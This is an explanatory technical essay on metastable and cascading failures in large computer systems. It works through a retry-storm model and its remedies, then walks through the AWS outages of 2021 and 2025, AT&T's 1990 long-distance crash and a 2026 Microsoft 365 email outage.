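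The paper does not give the sizes of its shocks, so suppose, for illustration, that a surge leaves 100 extra requests in the queue. The last of them waits about three steps, so nothing times out. The server can answer 35 requests per step and only 30 normally arrive, so it clears the backlog in 20 steps. The five extra answers per step during that time explain why the paper's graph shows a brief rise in goodput after a safe shock.

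Now suppose the surge leaves 300 requests. In the first four steps the server answers 140 of them, and the other 160 time out but stay in the queue. The retrier sends a copy of each. Meanwhile 120 new requests have arrived, so the queue contains 440. The server takes requests in order of arrival, and by the time it reaches the 120 new ones, they have timed out as well and the retrier has copied them. The server then spends nearly five steps answering the first 160 copies, although it has already answered the originals.

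From then on, the retrier sends every new request at least twice. The server receives 60 or more requests per step but can handle only 35, so the queue grows without limit. In the paper's simulation of an unsafe shock, goodput collapses this way and never recovers.

As in the opening example, neither component is broken, and each would succeed if the other behaved well. The server would clear its queue if it received fewer than 35 requests per step, and the retrier would clear its list if it received more useful answers than new requests.

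Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a component's potential as a number that measures how far it is from its normal condition. For the server, the potential is the number of requests in the queue beyond the 35 it can handle in the next step. For the retrier, it is the number of unanswered requests beyond a cutoff of 20. This cutoff is the server's spare capacity over one timeout of four steps, during which it can answer 140 requests and receives 120 new ones. Only other components or outside events can increase a component's potential.

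A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each can act in a way that raises the next one's potential or fails to reduce it when it is above zero. In the retry example, the retrier's copies lengthen the server's queue, and the server's repeated answers don't shorten the retrier's list. A metastable failure occurs if this cycle actually keeps the system away from its normal condition after outside events have returned to normal.

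The researchers prove that every metastable failure requires a metastable fault, a cycle of components in which each can harm the next. Without such a cycle, there is at least one component that the others can only help. That component returns to normal and stops causing trouble, which leaves a smaller group with no cycle. The same argument applies to that group, and so on until every component is back to normal. Engineers can therefore look for possible failures by checking components in pairs instead of analyzing the whole system at once.

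A system can have a fault and never fail. Whether it fails depends on the order in which things happen, which the researchers call scheduling. If helpful actions come first for long enough, the harmful ones die out.

### What the overload account misses

Farahbakhsh and colleagues use this analysis to criticize earlier work, including that of Huang and colleagues, for describing metastable failures mainly as overload that sustains itself, which they say "treats the fever, not the virus". A retry storm, for example, increases load and also reduces the server's useful capacity, because the server wastes time on duplicate requests. Each effect makes the other worse. The criticism is somewhat harsh, since Huang and colleagues identified feedback loops and allowed for both effects occurring together. But their definition requires the load to stay at or above capacity, and it doesn't explain why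 components that work well separately produce such a loop.

They also argue that blaming overload leads engineers to the wrong remedy. The standard response is to reject requests, which loses customers. In their model, doing the work in a different order would be enough.

Their last objection is that the overload account misses failures with other symptoms. They count Floyd and Jacobson's synchronized routers as an example that earlier studies overlooked. Their main case, which they know from the company's internal report, is an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users.

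The platform had a program called a cluster manager, which was meant to keep a minimum number of machines active. Each active machine regularly sent it a short message, or heartbeat, to show it was working. If a machine's heartbeats stopped, the manager treated it as crashed, sent it a command to sleep and woke an idle machine to replace it.

Suppose the platform needs ten active machines and three of them crash. The other seven now have over 40% more work each, and some become too busy to send heartbeats on time. The manager has already started waking three replacements, but waking a machine takes much longer than putting one to sleep. Before the replacements are ready, the manager puts several of the busy machines to sleep. When the replacements wake up, too few machines are sharing the load, so the replacements also become overloaded and miss their heartbeats.

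On the real platform, the number of active machines kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones were available again. The manager was replacing machines that seemed to have crashed, and the machines were putting their customers' requests first. The network was not losing or delaying messages, and nothing in the manager's or the machines' code pointed to a cause.

This case only partly supports the researchers' criticism. The failure appeared as an oscillation, which engineers looking for steadily low goodput might not recognize. But the loop depended on overloaded machines, and sending them fewer requests would probably have stopped it. The air-conditioning failure described below is similar in this respect.

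### A remedy based on the order of events

Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose two rules for systems whose faults engineers cannot remove. Components should postpone harmful actions while keeping the option to cancel them, and prioritize helpful actions until the whole system is back to normal.

To end the retry storm, the server could keep original requests and retries in separate queues and serve the original requests first. In the example with 300 waiting requests, the queue of original requests would then shrink by five per step, and after 60 steps the server would have answered them all, leaving the retrier nothing to retry. Exponential backoff also works in this model, because the growing waits eventually give the server time to catch up, but it makes some clients wait longer than necessary.

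This remedy would often be harder to apply in practice than in the model. The retrier in the model accepts an answer however late it arrives, but the clients in the opening example stopped listening after five seconds. With clients like those, a server wastes work when it processes old requests, even original ones. The server also needs a way to recognize retries.

The researchers designed a version of the cluster manager that waits before it puts a silent machine to sleep. The wait must be longer than a machine's wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If those are 60 seconds and 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. The extra 10 seconds are needed because machines can miss heartbeats at different times, and a sleep order triggered by an early miss could otherwise take effect before the replacement for a later one is ready. If every machine fell silent at the same moment,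 just over 60 seconds would be enough. When no idle machine is available to wake, the manager leaves the silent one running and tries again later.

The researchers proved that this manager always restores the required number of machines once the crashes stop. Their design does not require knowing why the machines missed their heartbeats, which engineers usually learn only after an outage. It does require an estimate of how long a machine takes to wake up. The proof assumes that machines stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, and that the manager's messages arrive reliably. The researchers worked with a model of the incident and do not report a trial on the platform itself.

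Engineers can occasionally remove the fault. With the look-aside cache, the application could choose a few database requests at random and never give up on them. Their answers would always reach the cache, so it would slowly refill no matter how overloaded the database was.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a "modest first step". It relies on a simplified model of the system, while real services run on tens of thousands of lines of code. Each proof covers only the kinds of shock the designers thought to include, and a loop can pass through something they left out. In one incident the researchers cite, an air-conditioning failure caused a server's processor to overheat, so a temperature-control program put the server to sleep. The program that distributed work mistook the sleeping server for an idle one and sent it more, which kept it hot. The designers could have found that loop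 in advance only if their model had included machine temperature.

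## Two Amazon outages: a failed backoff and a race

The usual protection against a retry storm is backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure before retrying. On December 7, 2021, backoff failed in many of Amazon's internal programs during an outage that lasted nearly seven hours, even though engineers had tested it well. In October 2025, the same region had an outage twice as long, which began when copies of one program interfered with each other.

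Amazon Web Services, or AWS, rents out computing power. Both outages hit us-east-1, its region in Northern Virginia and the largest it has.

### Clients that did not back off

AWS (2021) published its account of the first outage three days later. The region has a main network, which carries customers' programs and most AWS services, and an internal network for services the others rely on, such as monitoring and authorization. Networking devices connect the two.

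At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, an automated process began changing the capacity of a service on the main network. This unexpectedly caused a large number of clients on the internal network to open so many connections at once that they overwhelmed the devices between the networks. Messages slowed down or failed, and the clients responded with more connection attempts and retries, which kept the devices congested.

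Backoff should have broken this loop, but AWS says a "latent issue" kept the clients from backing off enough. The code had been running for many years, but the scaling process triggered behavior that the engineers had never observed. AWS has not explained what the issue was, so it's hard to judge whether better tests would have caught it. The loop looks like a metastable failure, but AWS doesn't report when the surge ended, so it's unclear whether the congestion outlasted its trigger.

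The engineers' monitoring data also had to cross the congested network, so they lost it almost immediately. They turned to logs, which showed errors in the internal DNS, the system that programs use to look up one another's addresses. DNS was a reasonable lead because every service needs it and its traffic seemed to be adding to the congestion. By 9:28 they had moved that traffic to other paths, which stopped the lookup errors but did not end the congestion.

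Over the next four hours, the engineers looked for the biggest sources of traffic, moved some of them to separate devices, switched off some services that used the network heavily, and added capacity. They still had no monitoring, and their deployment tools also ran on the internal network. They worked slowly on purpose because many customers' programs were still running normally and a careless change could have broken them. Congestion had eased considerably by 1:34 p.m., and the devices had fully recovered by 2:22.

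Customers had trouble finding out what was happening. The tool that updates AWS's public status page could not switch to its standby region, and the first successful updates came at 8:22 a.m., almost an hour into the outage. Customers could not open support cases until 2:25 p.m., because the support center also relied on the internal network.

Some services took longer to recover than the network did. Many servers of API Gateway, which passes requests to customers' programs, needed replacing. An automated process normally does this, but it has to start new virtual machines, and the outage had disabled that too. API Gateway largely recovered at 4:37 p.m., more than two hours after the network.

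AWS disabled the scaling process that had triggered the surge and promised not to resume it until the repairs were in place. It expected to fix the backoff code within two weeks, and it changed the network's configuration to protect the devices even if clients failed to back off again. It also planned a new status page and a support system running in several regions.

### Three enactors and one set of records

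The 2025 outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use to store their own data. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in DNS and gets back the numerical address of a load balancer, which passes requests to the servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. Software maintains their DNS records because the records change constantly as AWS adds capacity and hardware breaks.

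AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of that software. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists them and sets how much traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the enactor do the same work in three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

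Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a talk at Amazon's annual conference, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The designers thought it safe for two enactors to make changes at once, but found the system easier to reason about if enactors made changes one at a time. Each enactor therefore has to obtain a lock before it updates an endpoint, one of the several names that clients use to reach DynamoDB. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this system may have to restore DynamoDB, so its lock is a small record in Route 53 itself.

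If an enactor finds the lock taken, it backs off and tries again later. The designers didn't mind how often this happened to any one enactor, because only one of the three needs to succeed.

To install a plan, an enactor builds a complete new set of records and then changes a single top-level record to point to it. The older sets stay available for a while in case engineers want to go back to one. Route 53 might eventually run out of room for them, so after installing a plan, the enactor also deletes the sets from much older plans.

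### The race, step by step

The plan numbers below are the made-up ones from Howard's talk, and the letters are added for clarity.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110. It checks that this plan is newer than the one in force, which it is, and begins working through the endpoints.
2. At several endpoints, A finds that another enactor holds the lock. It backs off, tries again and loses again, several times in a row.
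3. The planner meanwhile keeps writing newer plans.
4. Enactor B picks up plan 145, makes the same check and quickly applies the plan to every endpoint.
5. B starts its clean-up and looks for plans much older than 145.
6. A finally obtains the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region. It installs plan 110 over plan 145 without checking again.
7. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The endpoint now points to nothing.

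The last step started the outage at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19. Anyone who looked up DynamoDB's address got a reply that reported no error but contained no address.

Programmers call this kind of race a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Enactor A correctly determined that plan 110 was newer than the plan then in force, but it acted much later, when a different plan was in force. The lock didn't help, because it only prevented two enactors from changing the same endpoint at the same moment. A had made its check before it began waiting for the locks, and nothing required it to repeat the check once it had one.

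Suppose enactor A has two steps, check and install, and enactor B has three, check, install and clean up. Suppose also that A's plan is old enough for B to delete, and that A can't install a plan B has already deleted. If each enactor does its own steps in order, the five steps can interleave in ten ways. Eight are harmless. In the other two, A checks before B installs, then installs after B has installed but before B cleans up. If A's check and installation were a single uninterruptible step, there would be only four possible orders, all harmless, even if B's steps stayed separate.

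In practice the two bad orders are far less likely than two in ten, because an enactor normally finishes soon after its check, and their rarity makes the defect hard to find. Howard said engineers might test this code a million times and never see the bad sequence, or see it once, assume it was a passing glitch and run the test again.

A model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events, is better suited to such defects. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled a simplified version of the system with one planner and two enactors. The checker found a failing sequence after recording about 23,000 states. The faster enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, but leaves plan 3 because it isn't old enough. The slower enactor then installs plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. The fix was to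 make the problematic steps indivisible.

In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, the blogger muratbuffalo (2025) had ChatGPT translate this model into another modeling language. The translation happened to treat all of an enactor's work as one action, and the race disappeared. Splitting the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up brought the race back. Both models rest on Amazon's published description and some guesses, so they are good evidence that the described sequence can happen, but not of what the real code looked like.

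### How one enactor fell so far behind

The designers had considered that an enactor might install a slightly outdated plan, which would have been harmless because another enactor would soon have replaced it with a newer one. They had not imagined that an enactor might install a plan so old that it was due for deletion.

Howard said the engineers would have expected the three enactors to lose the lock about equally often. But a run of losses will happen eventually if the contests are frequent enough. An enactor with an even chance of losing each contest will lose all ten in about one of every thousand sets of ten. In this outage, each loss also made the enactor wait while the others moved on to newer plans. The clients in 2021 did harm by retrying too soon, whereas here the wait contributed to the failure because the enactor then acted on a decision that no longer made sense.

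The number of plans mattered too. Most of them dealt with added capacity or routine shifts of traffic, which could have waited hours. Howard thinks the race would never have shown up if the planner had written fewer plans.

### Why the automation could not repair the record

The record stayed empty because all three enactors got stuck. They were still running, and the planner was still writing plans, so an enactor should soon have installed a new plan and fixed the record.

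This happened because of another safety feature, a rollback record that lets an engineer undo a change quickly. Whenever an enactor installs a plan, it also updates this record to point to the plan it is replacing. The two updates form a single transaction, so Route 53 makes both or neither. After the deletion, there was no previous plan for the record to point to. The enactors' code could not handle this, so every attempt to install a new plan failed. All three enactors ran the same code, so having three of them gave no protection.

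Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the defect in the rollback code was the real bug and that the race only exposed it. By Amazon's own account, an engineer who deleted the wrong record by hand would have caused the same outage. The article adds that straightforward code would have copied the useless old value into the rollback record and carried on, and that Howard's hour-long talk spent twelve seconds on this part. The criticism seems mostly right, since the race made DynamoDB unreachable but the rollback defect kept it that way for over two and a half hours. Howard said that AWS would have recovered very quickly without the stuck enactors, although he still thought it would have been a very large event.

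Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the incident, all of which engineers had added to make the system more reliable: the multiple enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record.

### Finding the fault

The engineers had too little information in 2021, but in 2025 they had too much, and some of it was misleading. Gergely (2025), in *How AWS deals with a major outage*, interviewed Gavin McCullagh, an Amazon engineer who worked on the incident from start to finish. More than 100 services were affected. A few seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts, an unrelated fault had started causing data loss on the network that connects one availability zone to the outside world. At 11:54 p.m. an automated tool detected that the two problems had started together and identified the network as a possible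 cause. The team worked on the network until 12:26 a.m., when a colleague's message made them realize there was a bigger problem.

ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which relies on measurements from outside Amazon, treats the lost data as the first symptom of the DynamoDB failure. McCullagh's account is more convincing here, since he was on the call and the responders treated the two as separate faults. But the mistake was easy to make, and the outside analysts had much the same evidence that had misled Amazon's own team.

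At 12:31 the team saw that DynamoDB's DNS records were wrong. Howard said one alarm had pointed directly at the cause, but it was among hundreds that went off for his team alone, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it. The plans had long random identifiers instead of simple numbers, which made them hard for tired people to compare. Several of the engineers who had built the enactor joined the call before 1 a.m., which doesn't fit well with some news coverage that blamed the slow response on experienced staff having left Amazon.

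They still had trouble repairing the records because the automation had been so reliable that nobody had ever needed to overwrite them by hand, and many of the repair tools worked only through the enactors. At 1:15 the team forced working addresses into the DNS servers of AWS's internal network, which brought back some internal services and tools. To restore service for customers, they stopped the automation, deleted the broken top-level record and made a new one that pointed to a backup set of records. DynamoDB's public name worked again at 2:25, and the last customers could connect by 2:40, once their machines had discarded the stored empty replies.

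The engineers knew by then that they were dealing with a race, but not exactly which one. The same software ran in every region and might have failed in any of them, so by 5:38 a.m. they had turned it off worldwide.

### Twelve more hours of failures

DynamoDB came back less than three hours into the fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage, and the recovery caused the remaining stages.

| Stage | Pacific time, October 19–20 | Origin |
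|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB has no address | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | The race, prolonged by the stuck enactors |
| Lease system collapses | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Recovery, as all the expired leases come due together |
| Network settings arrive late | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | Recovery, from the backlog of new and ended machines |
| Health checks remove healthy machines | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Recovery, because new machines lack network settings |

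#### The lease system

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager keeps track of the physical servers they run on. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it has to confirm every few minutes. EC2 won't start a new instance on a server without a lease. Confirming a lease requires DynamoDB, so while DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the region slowly expired. Instances already running were unaffected, but customers could not start new ones.

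At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to renew the leases. There were so many that its attempts timed out, and each failed attempt went back into the queue.

AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it amounts to the same trap as the retry storm in the opening example. No recovery procedure existed for it, so the engineers improvised, taking care not to make things worse. After trying several other fixes, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting some of the manager's machines. Restarting a machine emptied its queue, so new attempts could finish before they expired. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

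#### The network backlog

A new instance can't communicate until another program, the Network Manager, distributes the instance's network settings. The Network Manager now had to handle the new instances as well as all those that had shut down during the outage, and by 6:21 it was falling behind. Customers could start instances again, but the new ones had no working network connection for some time. Engineers reduced the load, and the Network Manager was distributing settings at normal speed again by 10:36. Engineers began lifting the limits on requests at 11:23 and finished at 1:50 p.m.

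#### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The late network settings also disrupted the Network Load Balancer, an AWS service that spreads traffic across a customer's machines. A separate system regularly tests the load balancer's own machines and the instances behind them, and takes any that fail out of service. It was testing new instances before their network settings had arrived, so healthy instances could alternate between failing and passing. Each time the result changed, the system removed machines from DNS or put them back.

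All this switching put extra load on the testing system and slowed it down. The delayed tests then triggered an automatic failover that took the load balancers in an entire availability zone out of service. If the remaining zones could not carry a customer's traffic, connections failed. A rule that makes sense when one machine breaks was removing working capacity on a large scale, rather like the cluster manager that put busy machines to sleep.

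The problems also spread to services that had already recovered. AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary login credentials, recovered at 1:19 a.m. but began to fail again at 8:31. Starting at 7:04 a.m., the failed tests caused the automation to shut down instances that ran part of Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. AWS could not replace them quickly because EC2 was still impaired.

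Engineers had noticed the failing tests at 6:52. At 9:36 they switched off the automatic failover, which let all the healthy machines return and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Redshift, which customers use to analyze data, took much longer to recover. It had tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and the replacements were stuck until EC2 could start instances again. AWS finished restoring Redshift at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than a day after the race.

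### What Amazon changed

For each stage, AWS announced a repair:

- **DNS records:** engineers would correct the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. They had a tested fix on October 22, installed it in the first region on October 24 and had it running everywhere by October 28.
- **Leases:** new tests would exercise the lease system's recovery, in addition to the existing tests of how it performs at large scale.
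- **Network settings:** the system would limit incoming work according to the length of its queue.
- **Health checks:** a new control would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed tests trigger a failover.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) observes that the last of these adds more automation to a system that automation had just disrupted. The article argues that such additions replace common, mild failures with rare and possibly severe ones, though it doesn't object to the change. It puts more weight on giving engineers controls, such as the switch that turned off the failover, that they can use when something unforeseen happens.

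DynamoDB's engineers are also dividing the service into cells, separate smaller copies that each have their own DNS name and software to manage it. A bad update could then take down one cell instead of a whole region. The engineers had started this work years earlier but had not yet reached the DNS software when the race occurred.

To test the fix, the engineers built the first formal model of this part of the system, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. Howard said the model showed that the original design was correct. Small changes over the years had made the code differ from that design, so a model made at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage. The engineers then had the assistant compare the model with the code running that night, and it found the differences that had led to the race. The assistant was less reliable at reading the logs. It identified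 a failure at 11:49:33 p.m. as the start of the trouble, although the record had been empty since 11:48.

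## Failures that pass from one copy to the next

During the 2025 Amazon outage, an automatic failover took the load balancers in a whole availability zone out of service, and the remaining zones had to carry the traffic. Failover, the automatic transfer of work from failed machines to working ones, lets a service keep running when hardware breaks, but every machine that fails adds to the work of the others. If the extra work makes some of those fail too, their work also moves to the remaining machines, causing a cascading failure.

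### How the survivors run out of capacity

Suppose identical servers share their work evenly and run at utilization *u*, the fraction of their capacity that is in use. If a fraction *f* of them fails, each survivor runs at

*u*/(1 − *f*)

If a fleet runs at 80% of its capacity, an illustrative figure, losing 14% of its servers raises the load on the rest to 0.80/0.86, or 93%, which they can still handle. If a tenth of the remaining servers then fail, 77.4% of the original fleet is left, and it would have to run at 103% of its capacity. The fleet can do all its work only while the fraction of servers lost, *f*, is less than 1 − *u*, where *u* is the fraction of capacity in use before any failures. Here that limit is 20%.

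Each failure also adds more load to the remaining servers than the one before. In a fleet of 100 servers at 80% load, the first failure adds 0.8 percentage points to the load on every other server. With 86 servers left, the next failure adds 1.1 points.

Going over 100% causes a cascade only if overloaded servers stop working altogether, for example because they run out of memory or a health check removes them. At 103%, servers that turned away the excess would still handle about 97% of the requests. Servers may also stop well below 100% if their software has a defect that appears under load. If *t* is the utilization at which a server stops, the cascade begins once *u*/(1 − *f*) reaches *t*. Identical servers with equal shares of the work all have the same *t* and approach it together, so there is no sturdier server to halt the cascade.

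GitHub had a failure of roughly this kind on October 5, 2026, according to Network Incidents, a website that explains outages. Because of a partial network fault, calls from the service that assigns jobs hung until they timed out, and the waiting calls piled up until the service ran out of memory. GitHub shifted jobs to a healthy region, which then failed too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines did not start within five minutes. Failover eventually helped, but GitHub also had to add capacity.

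### AT&T, January 15, 1990

Copies can also pass on a failure without passing on any load. In 1990, the telephone company AT&T carried over 70% of long-distance calls in the United States through 114 computerized switches, which directed each call toward its destination, according to the student paper *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995). AT&T had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down.

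On the afternoon of January 15, 1990, switches in AT&T's long-distance network began shutting down across the country, and they kept doing so for nine hours. Sims (1990) reported in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* that about half the calls on the network failed. It was a public holiday, with fewer calls than on a normal Monday.

In mid-December, AT&T had updated the software in every switch, a change meant to make the network recover faster. Previously, a switch returning to service sent its neighbors a message, and they double-checked that it was working. After the update, it began sending calls without that message, and its neighbors treated the first call as the sign that it was back.

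AT&T's official report, which Kemp (1990) reposted in *AT&T Crash Statement*, and comments by AT&T's Larry Seese, which Neumann (1990) reproduced in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, give the sequence:

1. At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls and began a routine recovery that lasts four to six seconds.
2. It told the neighboring switches to send it no new calls, and they marked it as out of service.
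3. It recovered and began sending calls again. Each call starts with a short message over a separate signaling network.
4. In each neighbor, a processor received the first of these messages and began to update its record of which switches were working. A flaw in the new program left this processor vulnerable for the next several seconds.
5. In some neighbors, two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time. They damaged some of the processor's data, and it shut down to reset itself.
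6. A backup processor took over. A second pair of closely spaced messages hit it while it was vulnerable too, and it also shut down, which cut the whole switch off from the signaling network.
7. That switch told its own neighbors that it was out of service, reset itself, and began sending calls again. Its neighbors were then in the same position as the New York switch's neighbors at step 4.

The original hardware problem lasted seconds, but the failure could continue as long as each returning switch knocked out at least one other on average. A switch that had recovered could fail again.

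Burke traces the flaw to one misplaced command. When a message arrived from a switch marked as out of service while the program was still handling an earlier message, the program should have skipped the status update and processed the call. The command made it skip the processing too. The program went straight to a later step that relied on that processing, and overwrote data it needed.

All the switches shared this defect, but a switch running on its own would never have failed from it. Seese said the messages would have caused no problem if they had arrived farther apart, so the outage was also a coordination failure.

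The need for close timing also helps explain why reducing traffic stopped the failures. If messages arrive at random moments, the number of close pairs rises with the square of the message rate, so halving the traffic cuts it to a quarter. Knocking out a switch took two close pairs, one for each processor, so the chance of that would fall to about a sixteenth, as long as close pairs are rare. Calls from a returning switch aren't quite random, because some have been waiting for it, but the chance should still fall much faster than the traffic.

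AT&T's standard procedures failed, and its engineers had to work out what was happening from the messages passing between the switches. They stabilized the network by suspending signaling traffic on backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors. By 11:30 p.m. the last link was clear. Burke credits the recovery to lighter traffic late in the evening, which would also have reduced the number of messages reaching those processors.

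On Tuesday the engineers went back to the previous program, and they later found the flaw and reproduced the failure in a laboratory. This makes it unlikely that intruders caused the failure, although someone had phoned reporters and claimed to have been inside the New York switch with a few friends at the time. Neumann also notes that AT&T was certain a hardware fault had triggered a software flaw.

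AT&T had tested the update rigorously, and it had run through the busy Christmas season without trouble. A test would have exposed the flaw only if a switch returned to service under traffic heavy enough for close pairs of messages to reach both processors of a neighboring switch within seconds.

### Microsoft 365, November 12–13, 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a large group of servers called a network gateway. On November 12, 2026, most of those servers stopped responding. Within about an hour, reports of problems had come from 74 countries and territories, according to Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026).

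#### A hidden defect and three ordinary conditions

The defect came from a July update to the gateway servers that was made to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

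About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic for Teams, its chat and meeting service, to the gateway that Exchange used. Microsoft has two gateway systems with different designs and regards moves between them as routine. Isolated server failures began in a few regions after the move.

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report of November 20 (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Either way, the company considered the remaining capacity sufficient. The last condition was the daily peak in North American traffic. According to the final report, the gateway could normally have handled all three conditions at once.

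Microsoft has not published the gateway's utilization, but a hypothetical example shows how such a judgment can go wrong. Suppose the servers would have run at 60% of their rated capacity with Teams added and every machine available. With 14% of the machines missing, the rest run at 70%, which looks safe. But if the defect makes a server lock up at 75%, losing another 7% of the remaining servers is enough to start a cascade. Engineers who knew *u* and *f* exactly but were wrong about *t* would still have expected no trouble.

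#### Why the tests missed it

The defect involved a lock inside each server, similar to the one that Amazon's DNS enactors had to take turns holding. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that contention (heavy competition for a lock) inside an internal Windows process used up the servers' processing power and memory.

Contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, the units that do a computer's work in parallel. Microsoft's load tests "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores", according to its report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

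Such a defect can go unnoticed on weaker machines. Suppose each request needs ten milliseconds of processing and must hold the lock for one of those milliseconds. The lock can then serve at most 1,000 requests a second, however many cores the machine has. An eight-core machine can process only 800 requests a second, so the lock always keeps up. A 32-core machine could process 3,200 a second without the lock, so its operator might well send it 2,000, and requests waiting for the lock would pile up.

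The tests also used a different mix of traffic. The gradual release could not make up for either gap, because the defect appeared only under a load that the gateway did not reach in those weeks. Google's gradual release in 2025 had missed a defect for a similar reason.

#### How it spread

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent that server's users to a healthy one. The extra traffic made the healthy server more likely to lock up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

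The analyst Doug Madory tracked the collapse from outside using traffic data from many broadband providers, and Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) presents his results. Exchange traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 to 17:34 UTC, just after 12:30 p.m. in New York. Most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. By 17:49, half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost more than half their normal traffic, and by 17:52 traffic had also fallen in London, Brazil and India. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

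Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others. The partitions did not contain this failure, and the preliminary report attributed that to "a separate issue". Without working partitions, the overload could spread through spare capacity abroad, and places where it was already evening went down along with Chicago.

The cascade was hard to recognize because a surviving server receives more requests both when traffic rises and when other servers fail. Microsoft's engineers received their first high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC but, according to Information Age, did not establish until about 19:20 that missing servers, rather than a rise in total traffic, were causing the overload.

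#### Why recovery took until the next morning

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12, 16:20 | First major alert, and official start of the outage |
| 17:35 | Exchange traffic collapses |
| 19:20 | Engineers understand the source of the overload |
| November 13, 07:20 | They begin to install a repair |
| 11:20 | Exchange traffic begins to recover |
| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
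| 16:10 | Official end of the outage |

By the official times, the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, while the collapse in Madory's data lasted almost 18 hours. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) also reports nearly 18 hours without email. The two figures don't conflict, because the official times include the slower trouble before and after the collapse.

Engineers restarted many servers on the first evening, but Outlook and phones had kept trying to connect, and the waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they returned. Infoblox found that connection attempts peaked at 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it. If attempts and responses normally match, only about one attempt in six got a response at the worst point. By then, the backlog could have kept the service down even without the original conditions, which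 makes this a metastable failure.

The formula for the survivors' load shows roughly how much traffic a returning server faced. With 80% of the fleet gone, each remaining server receives five times its normal load, and 68% more attempts raise that to over eight times. Actual traffic was spread less evenly, but no server could have handled anything close to that load, and adding servers a few at a time only exposed each of them to the same surge.

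Microsoft's automated recovery could not handle a failure this broad. The usual ways of undoing a change did not work quickly either, because the faulty update was months old, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier code. They took servers out of service in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region, then repaired them, restarted them and returned them to service. Using large groups makes sense here because the returning servers share the waiting traffic from the start.

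According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the engineers repaired servers in Asia Pacific first, then in Europe. Connection attempts jumped again when recovery began, because the waiting devices all reconnected, but this time the repaired servers stayed up.

### Protection that passes the failure on

In both outages, the failure spread through a mechanism that was supposed to contain it. An AT&T processor shut itself down when it found damaged data, to avoid spreading the problem. It then restarted, and the calls after the restart knocked out its neighbors. Microsoft's failover moved users away from servers that had locked up, which pushed other servers toward locking up too.

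These mechanisms work well against the faults engineers usually have in mind. If a server's power supply burns out, its work is harmless to the next server, so moving it is right. But if the work made the server fail, or there was too much of it, failover moves the cause of the failure to a machine with the same weakness. An automatic system that detects only that a server has stopped responding cannot distinguish these cases.

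Having no failover would have limited the damage in the Microsoft outage. In the illustrative fleet at 80%, losing 22.6% of the servers without moving their work would have cut off only 22.6% of the users. But without failover, users would also have lost service whenever their server broke on an ordinary day. The problem is less failover itself than the lack of a limit on it when many servers fail together.

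### Whether different software would have stopped the cascades

AT&T would very probably have fared better with different software on some of its switches. The switches' previous program could safely handle two messages arriving close together. If half the switches had kept that program, each returning switch would have had half as many neighbors it could disable. This would have slowed the failure's spread and might have stopped it, depending on how many neighbors a returning switch typically disabled.

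Keeping the old program only on the backup processors might have worked better. The first close pair would still have shut down the main processor, but the backup would have survived the second, and the switch would have stayed connected. The two programs would have needed a common way to signal that a switch was back in service, because the update had changed how switches did this.

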